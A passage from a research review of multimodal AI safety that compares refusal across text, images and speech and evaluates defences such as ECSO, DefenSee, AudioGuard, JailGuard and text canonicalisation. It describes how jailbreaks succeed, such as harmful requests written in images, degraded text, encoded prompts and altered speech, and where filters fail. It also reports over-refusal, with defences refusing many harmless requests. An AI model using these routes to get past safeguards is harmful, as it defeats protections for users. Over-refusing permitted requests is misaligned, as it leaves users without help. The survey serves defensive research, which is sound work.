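| 1 | −1 point | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |

These results are weaker evidence than the neuron search. Removing 50 random directions also cut refusals of images by 25 points. Once that effect is subtracted, removing one chosen direction cuts refusals by 25 points, removing five by 22, and removing fifty by 28, so removing more directions adds little. The effect on text is so small throughout that it is hard to tell whether it has levelled off.

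The comparison between text and images also covers only four models, all from the Qwen family. In two of them, the effect on text kept growing as the number of directions rose from 5 to 50, from 2 points to 7 in one and from 3 to 8 in the other. The neuron search gives good reason to think that visual safety doesn't depend on a few neurons, unlike text safety in some models, but how many directions it needs is still unsettled.

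### Written words and harmful scenes

To see what triggers a refusal, Li and colleagues built a second benchmark from 472 harmful requests. They used eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photo, a harmful picture, and the request itself written in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster. They paired each condition with each of three typed queries: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and the neutral request about the activity in the image. This made 24 versions of each request, or about 11,300 inputs per model.

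The table gives the percentage of inputs that three of the models refused. "Written request" means the version in plain type.

| Typed query | Image | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 97.8 | 92.3 | 99.6 |
| Harmful request | Harmful picture | 96.8 | 91.5 | 98.1 |
| Neutral request | Harmful picture | 88.7 | 57.8 | 93.4 |
| Neutral request | Written request | 97.6 | 89.2 | 100.0 |
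| Unrelated question | Harmful picture | 24.8 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Unrelated question | Written request | 54.5 | 19.4 | 10.6 |

These models refused nearly all the typed harmful requests, with or without a harmful picture, partly because the researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused in plain text. The neutral request is more informative because only the image is then harmful. All ten models refused more often when the image contained the harmful request as text than when it showed a harmful scene. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends more on the text a model can read in an image than on the harm the image shows.

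This comparison is slightly biased against images. Even a model that understood both a written request and a scene perfectly might refuse the request more often, because only the request states what the person wants.

When the typed question was harmless and unrelated to the image, Qwen3.5-9B and its reasoning variant refused more often if the image showed a harmful picture than if it contained a written request. The other eight models did the opposite. A lower refusal rate is better here because the question deserves an answer. Perhaps the two Qwen models are better at recognising that the words in the image are unrelated to the question.

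The benchmark also shows that refusal often survives a change of modality. With the neutral request, the ten models refused between 62% and 100% of the requests written in an image. These results look much better than Llama 4's in the October 2025 experiments, but they don't show that newer models have solved the problem, because Kumar and colleagues used different requests and altered some of the images.

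### A weaker and later refusal signal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured how strongly each layer of a model leans towards refusal before the model writes anything. They collected words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". At each layer, they then converted the activations at the end of the prompt into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, as a model normally does only at its last layer to choose its next word. The strength of the refusal signal at layer l is the cosine similarity

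F<sub>l</sub> = (h<sub>l</sub> · r) / (‖h<sub>l</sub>‖ ‖r‖)

where h<sub>l</sub> contains the word scores and r has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word. The signal is strong when the refusal words score highly compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

An openly harmful question produced a strong signal, with or without a matching image. An indirect question produced a weaker signal that peaked in a later layer, and the signal for a question that relied on a generated image peaked later still. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signal is delayed because the model first has to work out what the image adds to the question.

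Adding an image to an openly harmful question did not weaken the signal much. This agrees with the high refusal rates Li and colleagues found for typed harmful requests. The delay seems to arise when the model needs the image to understand the request. It is less clear whether the delay causes the failures, since an obscure request might both produce a late signal and get past the model for some other reason.

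Jiang and colleagues built a detector by summing the signal over the layers where it best distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones. They measured how often the detector ranked a random unsafe input above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL, all older models. The models' activations could therefore often be used to detect unsafe inputs, even for types of attack that could get past their refusals.

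Speech models also seem to depend on the backbone for refusal. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied five models that take audio. They took the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, removed it at one place in the network at a time, and compared the model's scores for opening words typical of refusal and of compliance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal words normally scored 6.85 higher. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 eliminated this difference, while removing the equivalent direction at the projection changed almost nothing. Harmful and harmless prompts were already easy to tell apart at layer 8, but removing the direction there had little effect, so a layer can represent danger without refusal depending on it.

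All the main recordings in this study were plain synthetic readings of typed prompts. The results help explain why refusal carries over to plain speech, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, but not why attacks using altered speech succeeded so often in the October 2025 experiments. Models are also not always less safe with speech than with text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi4 gave more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text, though the differences were small.

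### When the danger is in the combination

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge images and text together, using 8,187 pairs of real images and texts. Human annotators labelled the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material such as an educational question about a sensitive subject. Seventeen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled the pairs.

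Most models were right at least 90% of the time on plainly unsafe material. When the image and text were each safe alone but unsafe together, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% in the five models the paper compares in detail. These percentages are rough because the annotation figures suggest that the benchmark has only about 40 such pairs. The models also often labelled safe or borderline pairs too severely because one part looked unsafe.

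In 34% of the wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly when it saw them separately. In the other 66%, it had mislabelled at least one of them. Palaskar and colleagues take the 34% as evidence that the models understood each part but failed to combine them. But a model can label a part correctly without fully understanding it. For example, it can label a rooftop photo "safe" without noticing that the person is near the edge, which makes the photo dangerous when paired with "I want to fly". Some of the 34% may therefore be failures to recover the content.

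The models' verdicts on image-text pairs agreed more closely with their verdicts on the text alone than with those on the image alone, which suggests that they underused the images. Asking them to analyse the image, the text and the combination in turn helped the weaker models. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of a model's labels that are correct, rose from 46 to 54. The same instructions changed the scores of Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 and a larger Qwen model by one point or less, and all of them remained far below the human score of 91.

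A smaller test measured refusals instead of labels. Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe pairs and 62% of borderline ones when Palaskar and colleagues instructed it to be harmless, and 54% and 10% when they instructed it to be helpful. The pairs were the same, so the instruction changed how readily the model refused without making it much better at telling unsafe pairs from borderline ones.

### Which step fails?

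Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the safety check fails at acting on its verdict, since GPT-4 could decode the request but often failed to refuse it. The late signal that Jiang and colleagues found suggests the same, as does the dependence of refusal on later layers in speech models. Palaskar and colleagues' results suggest that the check fails at combining the parts. Li and colleagues' results don't clearly identify the step that fails. A model that refuses a written request but answers a question about a harmful scene may have recognised the harm and failed to act, or may never have recovered the harm from the picture. Li and colleagues changed only the backbone in their experiments, so they could not rule out a fault in the encoder or the projection.

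Other evidence suggests more directly that models recover unsafe content less well from images than from text. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The classifiers separated safe from unsafe inputs with about 90% accuracy when a caption replaced the image, but only about 65% when the model received the image itself. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) found that in successful attacks on Qwen2-VL, the vectors for the image stayed further from the model's representations of unsafe concepts than in failed attacks.

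This is hard to reconcile with *HiddenDetect*, whose detector scored 0.997 on one set of image attacks against a version of LLaVA. A classifier trained on the activations should generally detect at least as much as a fixed list of refusal words, so the disagreement more likely comes from the test data. When safe and unsafe inputs also differ in style, they are easier to separate, and a detector can score well without recognising the danger.

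Studies also disagree about how an image affects the refusal signal. Zou and colleagues found that adding an image moved activations towards those of harmless text, so a classifier trained on text labelled about 70% of the unsafe inputs as safe. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found the opposite in newer models, most clearly in Gemma 3. Both safe and unsafe images leaned towards refusal along the refusal direction, which separates refused from accepted requests. The two separated properly only after they subtracted the average activation for plain coloured images, a correction they use to steer models towards refusing unsafe inputs.

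Part of this disagreement may come from differences in what was measured. Zou and colleagues checked which side of a boundary between safe and unsafe text the activations fell on, while D'Incà and colleagues measured how closely the activations aligned with the refusal direction. An input's activations can align with that direction without crossing the boundary.

Models also differ in how an image affects their refusals. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding a blank image to a typed harmful request raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 86% to 96% but lowered GLM-4.1V's from 79% to 72%. A blank image has no content to misread, so its presence alone must have changed how readily the models refused. Pushing every image input towards refusal might help GLM-4.1V, but it would probably make Qwen3-VL-2B worse, since that model already refuses 42% of harmless questions when a harmful picture accompanies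 them.

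## Does converting every input to plain text solve the problem?

If a model refuses typed requests most reliably, a system could turn every image and recording into text and judge the text. This form of canonicalisation promises the invariance that a check on meaning needs. Let c be the conversion and g a check that works on text, so that the complete check is f(x) = g(c(x)). If the conversion undoes a transformation T, so that c(T(x)) = c(x), then

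f(T(x)) = g(c(T(x))) = g(c(x)) = f(x)

If the developer converts every input to plain text first, the verdict can't depend on the input's form, whichever text check they use. For example, a spoken question and its typed original become the same string before the check runs.

The conversion can produce different texts for inputs that mean the same thing, which may let a disguised request through. It can also produce the same text for inputs that mean different things, such as the laughing and tearful versions of "I want to fly".

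Recent evidence supports the premise that models handle harmful text more safely than harmful images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three reasoning models written safety guidance along with 100 harmful instructions. When the instructions moved from text into images, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision. But even a perfect conversion to text would only bring R1-OneVision back down to 25.3%.

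### ECSO: answer, check, caption, answer again

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ECSO, an early method of this kind based on two observations about five open models. First, when harmful typed questions came with harmless photos that the models did not need to answer them, four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the photos, all five did so nearly 100% of the time. Second, the models were much better at judging answers than at refusing questions. Given 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe, two of the models classified more than 95% correctly, and including the image made little difference.

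ECSO combines these observations in four steps:

1. The model answers the user's question about the image as usual.
2. The same model receives the question and its own answer, and judges whether the answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption for the image. It sees the user's question while doing so, which helps it include the details that the question depends on.
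4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Suppose an image contains a written request for help breaking into a bank account, and the typed prompt asks only for the steps. The model may comply at first, but its self-check flags the answer. A caption of the image then repeats the request as text, and the model refuses it.

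Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in which the image carries most of the harm. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| What the image contains | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| A generated picture | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Written words | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| Both | 48.8 | 86.4 |

The paper lists starting averages of 31.7% and 32.1% for the last two rows, but its results for individual subjects average 48.1% and 48.8%, and these higher averages also fit the gains it reports. The figures cover eight of the benchmark's 13 subjects. Gou and colleagues left out the other five because even text-only models did badly on them, so ECSO had little text safety to restore.

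Performance on ordinary tasks fell little. On three benchmarks of harmless questions, the self-check raised false alarms on 0% to 4.6% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The largest drop in any score was 0.6 points, on a multiple-choice test called MMBench, and some scores rose slightly. One reason is that after a false alarm the model still answers, using the caption instead of the image. When Gou and colleagues replaced the last two steps with a plain refusal, LLaVA's score on another benchmark fell from 1,865 to 1,847.

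### How much of the gain comes from the conversion?

LLaVA gave harmless answers 81.9% of the time on the typed version of MM-SafetyBench, and did better on the image version with ECSO. Conversion to text alone can't explain why it scored higher with ECSO than on typed prompts. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to ECSO's instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Gou and colleagues also tried keeping the image alongside the caption at the last step. On the harmful typed questions with harmless photos, LLaVA's rate of harmless answers fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. Removing the image therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 71 points by which ECSO had raised the rate, although Gou and colleagues conclude that it is the key to safer answers. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, as one would expect when the harm is in the image.

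Much of the remaining gain may come from ECSO's self-check. The check evaluates the model's answer, so ECSO works partly as an output filter. That answer is text whether the request was typed, spoken or drawn.

A retest on newer models supports this reading. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent encoded typed requests to five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One encoding succeeded 83% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both with and without ECSO. ECSO cut the rate to 10% when the researchers attached an unrelated image, and to 14% when they attached a blank white one. A caption of a blank image contains nothing about the request, so converting the image to text can't have produced the improvement.

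The likely explanation is that ECSO re-checks answers only when the input includes an image. Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the commercial systems, but they found the same pattern, with smaller effects, in three open models that they ran without any other filter. A developer could close this gap by checking every answer, whether or not the input includes an image.

Attaching an image to every request would be a poor substitute. Without ECSO, adding an unrelated image raised the refusal rate for harmless questions from 3–22% to 20–79%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues saw a milder effect with a blank image, which made some models refuse more often.

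### DefenSee: several descriptions of one image

ECSO lets the model answer before it examines the image closely. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) borrows the idea of basing the judgement on text but describes the image first. It prepares several views of each image. One tool highlights the regions that an image model relies on most and least, another cuts out the main object, and a third reads any written words. GPT-4o then describes the highlighted regions and the cut-out object.

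A template combines these descriptions with the written words and the user's typed prompt. It instructs the protected model to act as a security auditor, refuse the combined request if it is harmful, and answer it otherwise. The paper calls this a cross-modal consistency check, but the system makes one judgement on the combined text and never compares verdicts from different modalities.

On all 13 subjects of MM-SafetyBench, DefenSee cut the attack success rate from 46–49% to 0.9–1.7% for MiniGPT-4, and from around 40% to 0.12% or less for a version of LLaVA. Each request took 6.7 seconds with DefenSee, 5.2 seconds with no defence, and more than 15 seconds with ECSO, which calls the model up to four times.

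DefenSee rejected 12–14% of 218 harmless questions, while ECSO rejected 3–4%. Wang and colleagues counted only rejections on this test, so their results don't show whether the remaining answers were still correct. A description that omits a number from a chart could make an answer wrong without causing a refusal.

ECSO did badly in Wang and colleagues' comparison, with attack success rates of 43% and 35%, not far below those with no defence. They attribute this to its reliance on the protected model's own ability to recognise harm. The scoring may also have made ECSO look worse than it was. Each rate is the average of two measures, one from a language-model judge and one from a search for stock refusal phrases. The search counts any answer without such a phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, and ECSO is designed to give harmless answers rather than refusals.

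In DefenSee's own results for images that combined pictures and words, the phrase search gave a rate of 1.79% and the average was 0.92%, so the judge must have found almost no harmful answers. Readers therefore can't tell from the averages how many harmful answers ECSO prevented.

The extra views seem to contribute little. Removing any one of the three tools raised the phrase-search rate from 1.79% to between 1.90% and 2.26%, a difference of two to eight answers out of 1,680. GPT-4o's descriptions and the strict template probably contribute more. GPT-4o is also far more capable than the small models in the test, so DefenSee tests a strong model reading images for a weak one. Ball and colleagues' theorems cover the reverse case, in which the filter is weaker than the model it protects.

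DefenSee also has a gate that controls whether the defence runs. The gate measures how closely an input resembles small sets of known attacks and known harmless questions. Wang and colleagues chose its thresholds using samples from the same two benchmarks on which they report results. An attack in a new form might resemble the harmless examples closely enough to skip the defence, even if the defence would have described it well. The low attack success rates are therefore weak evidence of how DefenSee handles changes of form outside those benchmarks.

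### Transcribing before judging

Written words in an image are simpler to convert than scenes because they have a correct transcript. A model may even be able to transcribe them without extra tools. Song, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on degraded images of harmful text in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*. They prompted the model to transcribe the text exactly, then assess whether the transcript was harmful, and only then answer or refuse.

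The attack success rate for Qwen3-VL fell from about 67% to 4%. None of the three models tested refused any of 300 harmless questions about documents, which is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1%. The answers also matched the correct text more closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.39 to 0.55, Doubao's from 0.35 to 0.48 and GPT-4.1's from 0.21 to 0.36. Careful transcription evidently helps with reading as well as safety, at least on documents. However, output was 102% longer on average, which makes every answer slower and more expensive.

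Song and colleagues describe the procedure with the equation

P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T)

where I is the image, T the transcript, S the safety assessment and R the response. According to the equation, the image affects the assessment only through the transcript. A prompt can't guarantee this, because the image remains part of the model's input while it writes all three parts. If the image itself makes the model less likely to refuse, that effect could persist. ECSO avoids the problem by removing the image before the final answer, and a developer could do the same here by making the assessment in a separate call.

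The results for Qwen3-VL suggest that the simpler version is often good enough for written words. Song and colleagues call it a minimal mitigation for hard-to-read inputs and do not present it as a general safety filter. They did not test it on images that are dangerous because of the scene they show.

### What captions leave out

The same scene can be described accurately in different ways. One photo could be captioned "a person looks out over a city at dusk" or "a person stands on the edge of a roof, outside the railing". If the photo comes with the words "I want to fly", only the second caption reveals the danger. Converting the photo to text lets the safety check read both parts together, so it can catch an input that is harmful in combination, but only if the caption includes the detail that makes it harmful.

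Showing the captioner the user's question helps with ordinary tasks. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the question depended on where two elephants were standing, and the caption included their positions only when the model had seen the question. But a question is less reliable for identifying danger. "I want to fly" doesn't mention a railing, and "how do I get rid of this?" doesn't identify what the caption has to name.

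ECSO may also fail on the rooftop photo because it writes a caption only after the self-check has flagged the first answer, and a cheerful reply about following one's dreams looks harmless as text. The self-check has access to the image, so it might detect the roof, but if the model missed the danger when it answered, it may well miss it again.

A developer could ask for captions that list every possible hazard. These would mention the edge of the roof, but also the kitchen knife in a cooking photo and the drop below a hang-glider. The text check would then have to distinguish the hazards that matter from those that don't, and it might refuse harmless requests because the caption made them sound dangerous. Using a stronger captioner, as DefenSee does, reduces perception errors but doesn't determine which accurate details the caption should include.

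### Checking the transcript or the sound

Speech looks better suited to conversion than photos, since speech recognition is mature and most spoken requests consist of words. But a transcript usually leaves out the speaker's age and identity, tone of voice, and sounds such as gunshots or screams. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a guard that examines both the words and the sound.

One part of AudioGuard transcribes the recording with the speech recogniser Whisper and gives the transcript to a text classifier. Another part listens to the recording for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and dangerous sounds. Each part produces scores between 0 and 1, and a set of rules combines them. A rule r applies when

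s<sub>k</sub> ≥ τ<sub>k</sub> for every sound cue k in r, and c<sub>l</sub> ≥ τ<sub>l</sub> for every content category l in r

where s and c are the scores for sound and content, and τ is the threshold for each. Suppose a rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A recording that scores 0.9 for a child's voice and 0.8 for sexual content is blocked, but a child's question about homework passes. The rule can therefore catch a combination that neither the transcript nor the voice would reveal alone.

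Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models, which they prompted to identify the speaker and judge the content. The table gives accuracy on the spoken part of their own benchmark:

| System | Content correct | Content and sound both correct |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% |

AudioGuard and Gemini 3 were equally good at judging what people said. Almost the whole gap between them comes from recognising who was speaking. To get the sound right, a model sometimes had to name a public figure from the voice, in an exact format. AudioGuard's classifier had been trained for that task, but a general model could fail it and still recognise that a request was dangerous.

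The choice of recordings also favours a check on sound, because Kang and colleagues kept only harmful examples that ordinary transcript filters had failed to flag. The benchmark shows that such recordings exist, but not how common they are among real requests.

A transcript check has no words to examine in recordings without speech. AudioGuard classified 87.6% of these recordings correctly, and Gemini 3 74.9%. The size of that lead is uncertain, because Gemini 3 scored only 57.3% on the same recordings in the paper's separate results for sound alone.

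Transcription errors were manageable in English. Kang and colleagues trained the text classifier on text converted to speech and back, to expose it to typical recognition mistakes. This raised its accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6%. Background noise and overlapping sound lowered AudioGuard's combined accuracy from 83.2% to 79.3%. The classifier performed much worse in the 16 other languages, with F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.69 compared with 0.86 in English, partly because its training used only English labels.

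### What audio defences cost

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording, which could be acceptable in many services. Refusals of harmless requests are a more serious drawback. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed audio defences in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* and tested two of them on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The two defences were VoiceShield, an input guard built on Whisper, and a prompt that told the model to be careful.

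| Defence | Average attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield added only 0.14 seconds of delay and cut the attack success rate for openly harmful speech from 17.6% to 0.4%. When an attacker could try up to 20 spoken versions of the same request, the rate fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%. A perfect transcript would remove differences in accent, emotion and speed between these versions. But we can't tell from the results whether VoiceShield failed to recognise the words or recognised them and misclassified the request, so we don't know how well a separate transcript check would work.

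The defensive prompt cut that 45.8% to 9.8%, but the models then refused nearly half of all harmless requests. Few people would keep using a voice assistant that refused so often. Even without a defence, the models refused 17% of harmless requests, so a converter that accurately turned spoken requests into text might improve both columns of the table. Feng and colleagues did not test such a converter on its own.

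### Undoing disguises in typed text

Canonicalisation is most exact when the input is already text and someone has only changed its characters. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish safety classifier that labels text as hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. They altered 520 prompts in several ways and counted how many of the classifier's labels changed. They then added a step that tries to undo the alterations before classification.

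| Alteration | Labels changed | Labels changed after undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 5.5% | 0% |
| Numbers in place of letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Extra spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accent marks removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Look-alike letters are the easiest to convert back because each one has a known counterpart. A Cyrillic "а" in the middle of a Polish word is almost certainly a disguised Latin "a", and swapping it back restores the original text. Other alterations are ambiguous, such as a "1" that could stand for an "i", an "l" or the number one. Removing accent marks also loses information. *Sąd* means "court" and *sad* means "orchard", so without the mark, readers can tell them apart only from context. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accent marks.

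A label that doesn't change can still be wrong. At the same settings, the classifier wrongly flagged 57.8% of the harmless texts in a Polish hate-speech test.

Górski and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is "a partly closed loop", because they wrote both the alterations and the code that reverses them. By contrast, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a standard text normaliser merged none of the 100 variants of each request in a published attack.

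### When conversion works, and who bears its errors

Converting inputs to plain text, or canonicalisation, works when its designers know the transformation and can reverse it, and when the text keeps everything relevant to the safety decision. Look-alike letters, clear print and most plain speech meet these conditions. Conversion fails on an encoding its designers didn't anticipate, because it doesn't restore the original request. It can also fail on the rooftop photo and the child's voice, even when the caption or transcript is accurate, because the text may omit the detail that makes the input dangerous.

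Whether a transformation is reversible also depends on the user. A speech recogniser may convert one person's speech perfectly but garble the same sentence from someone with a stammer, a strong regional accent or slurred speech after a stroke. A system that transcribes images may likewise misread shaky handwriting. If the system mistakes a harmless word for a dangerous one, it refuses a request that it would have answered for somebody else. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests from most people but 15% from people whose speech it often mishears. Someone in the second group who asks 20 harmless questions a day would have three refused on average, instead of one.

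Feng and colleagues warn that safety may vary with accent, age and recording conditions. Their test used synthetic speech, so it couldn't measure by how much. AudioGuard scores lower in languages other than English, which suggests the differences could be large. A guard that analyses the sound itself could also treat people unequally, for example by classifying an adult with a high voice as a child.

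Transcription errors can lead to wrong answers as well as refusals. If a system answers from the transcript alone, as ECSO answers from its caption, a person whose speech is transcribed incorrectly may get a confident answer to the wrong question. The system could check the transcript but answer from the original recording, which would protect the quality of the answer. However, an attacker could then exploit any difference between the transcript and the model's interpretation of the recording.

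Another option is to let the user correct the transcript before the system checks it. If the model then answers only the corrected text, an attacker gains nothing by approving a harmless misreading of a harmful request. Correcting a transcript takes honest users a few seconds, and those whom the system often mishears would have to do it more often. This approach is practical only for words, since few people would want to proofread a description of everything in a photo.

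## Can disagreement between modalities reveal an attack?

A system that converts a recording to text relies on the text being accurate. Kumar and colleagues suggested a cross-modal consistency check, in which the system keeps both versions and compares its verdicts on them. This check doesn't need a list of known disguises, because if two inputs mean the same thing and get different verdicts, at least one verdict must be wrong.

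Researchers use consistency to measure how evenly a model treats the same request in different modalities, to flag suspicious live requests, and as a training goal. A consistency measure that is useful in testing may not detect attacks well in live use, because researchers already know which test requests are harmful, while a live system has to work without that information.

### Measuring how evenly a model refuses

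In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 inputs. The forms include typed text, speech with and without noise, written words in images, generated pictures and videos, and combinations of these. Two language models checked that the generated pictures and videos still matched the original requests, and people settled the cases still in dispute.

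A model that can't make out a request may look safe, because its confused answer contains nothing harmful. Pan and colleagues therefore also asked each model a harmless question about what it perceived in the input, and scored only the inputs that it described correctly. Among those, the conditional attack success rate (C-ASR) is the share that got a harmful answer, and the conditional refusal rate (C-RR) is the share that the model refused. One score combines them:

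Safety-score = (1 − C-ASR) × (1 + 0.5 × C-RR) / 1.5

Suppose a model understands only 40 of 100 noisy recordings, and of those 40 it gives harmful answers to 10 and refuses 20. Its ordinary attack success rate is only 10%, but over the recordings it understood, its C-ASR is 25% and its C-RR is 50%, for a Safety-score of 0.63. If a later version understands more recordings but is no safer on the ones it understands, its ordinary attack success rate will rise towards 25%.

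The consistency score is e<sup>−5σ</sup>, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's 24 Safety-scores. A model with the same Safety-score in every form gets 1. A model that scores 0.9 in half the forms and 0.5 in the other half has a σ of 0.2 and a consistency score of 0.37.

| Model | Safety: one modality | Safety: image or video, speech and text | Safety: average of all forms | Consistency |
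|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Unified-IO2 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

Unified-IO2 was the most consistent of the 11 models and also the least safe, because it gave harmful answers in every form. VITA-1.5 did as well as any model on single modalities but much worse on combinations. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni scored above 0.6 on both average safety and consistency. But Gemini 3 Pro's published scores look too high. On inputs that combine speech, text and an image or video, its C-ASR of 28% and C-RR of 64% give a Safety-score of about 0.64, while the paper lists 0.75.

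The consistency score compares averages, so it can miss disagreement about individual requests. If a model refuses one half of the requests when they are typed and the other half when they are spoken, both forms get the same Safety-score, even though the model treats every request inconsistently. The score therefore can't show how well an alarm would work, because an alarm has to work on individual requests.

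*VoxSafeBench* (2026) compares speech with transcripts more directly. Models refused openly harmful requests about as reliably in speech as in text. When the danger lay in a cue outside the words, they responded safely to almost every item if the researchers wrote the cue into the transcript, but much less often if they were given the recording. Sometimes they missed the cue, and sometimes they detected it but didn't act on it. In a privacy test, GPT-4o's audio version detected background speech 57.5% of the time but acted on it only 8.3% of the time.

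### Early alarms: CIDER and JailGuard

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, presented an alarm called CIDER. Its target is images whose pixels an attacker has subtly adjusted, using an optimisation program, to make a model comply. Xu and colleagues found that such an image ends up closer to the harmful question than an ordinary photo does, when an image encoder and a text encoder represent both as vectors. Removing noise from the image weakens this resemblance. CIDER denoises the image in stages and raises an alarm if, at any stage,

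sim(text, original image) − sim(text, denoised image) > τ

where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a threshold. The warning sign is therefore a suspicious match between the modalities, which fades after denoising, and not a disagreement between them.

CIDER detected about 80% of 800 attacks of this kind and cut the attack success rate against LLaVA from 60% to 0%. But it lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 30%, even though Xu and colleagues had set the threshold to let 95% of clean images through. They chose that threshold using harmful questions paired with clean photos, whereas in ordinary use the photo usually matches the question. Denoising can therefore reduce the similarity between them more, which may explain the extra false alarms. Xu and colleagues say that CIDER may not work on other kinds of attack. For example, a plain photograph of a typed question contains no adjusted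 pixels to detect.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares versions of an input within one modality. It makes eight altered copies, for instance by rotating or blurring an image, and collects the model's answer to each. Small changes often break an attack, so some copies may get a harmful answer and others a refusal, while the answers to a harmless question tend to stay similar. JailGuard raises an alarm if any two answers differ by more than a threshold, or if all eight are refusals.

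In a test on 400 image attacks and 600 harmless inputs, JailGuard detected 88% of the attacks, and 74% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it also flagged 124 of the harmless inputs, a false positive rate of about 21%. The true rate may be higher, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using 70% of the data they tested it on.

JailGuard also depends on the protected model refusing at least some of the copies. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it detected 94% of attacks on GPT-4V but only 32% of those on InstructBLIP, a model with weaker safety training. A request in large, plain type could remain readable after a slight rotation, and if the model then gave the same harmful answer to all eight copies, JailGuard would not detect the attack.

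### Comparing a recording with its transcript

Nobody seems to have published a test of an alarm that goes off when the verdict on a recording or image differs from the verdict on its transcript, but some limits of such an alarm are already clear.

If the system would block the transcript but allow the recording, it should probably block the request, because models refuse most reliably in text. But a system that checked only the transcript would also have blocked it. Comparing the two helps only when the system would allow the transcript but block the recording, perhaps because the speaker is crying while saying "I want to fly". In practice, treating disagreement as an alarm is therefore the same as blocking a request whenever either check would.

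How much a second check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1% of attacks and wrongly flag about 4% of harmless requests. If they always err on the same inputs, together they still miss 10%, and the second check wastes computing power. Two checks that use the same language backbone are likely to share many errors.

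When a text and an image are harmful only in combination, separate checks may agree that each is safe, and both may be correct. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tested safety filters on an attack that relies on what a model infers from a scene. The attack succeeded 87% of the time. Two text filters flagged none of the questions, and an image guard flagged 22% of the images. An alarm for disagreement between the text and image verdicts would have caught the same 22% as the image guard alone, because both verdicts were "safe" for the other 78%.

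Comparing the rooftop photo with its caption doesn't help either if the model fails to detect the edge of the roof in both. A comparison is more likely to work if it includes the model's output for the text and image together.

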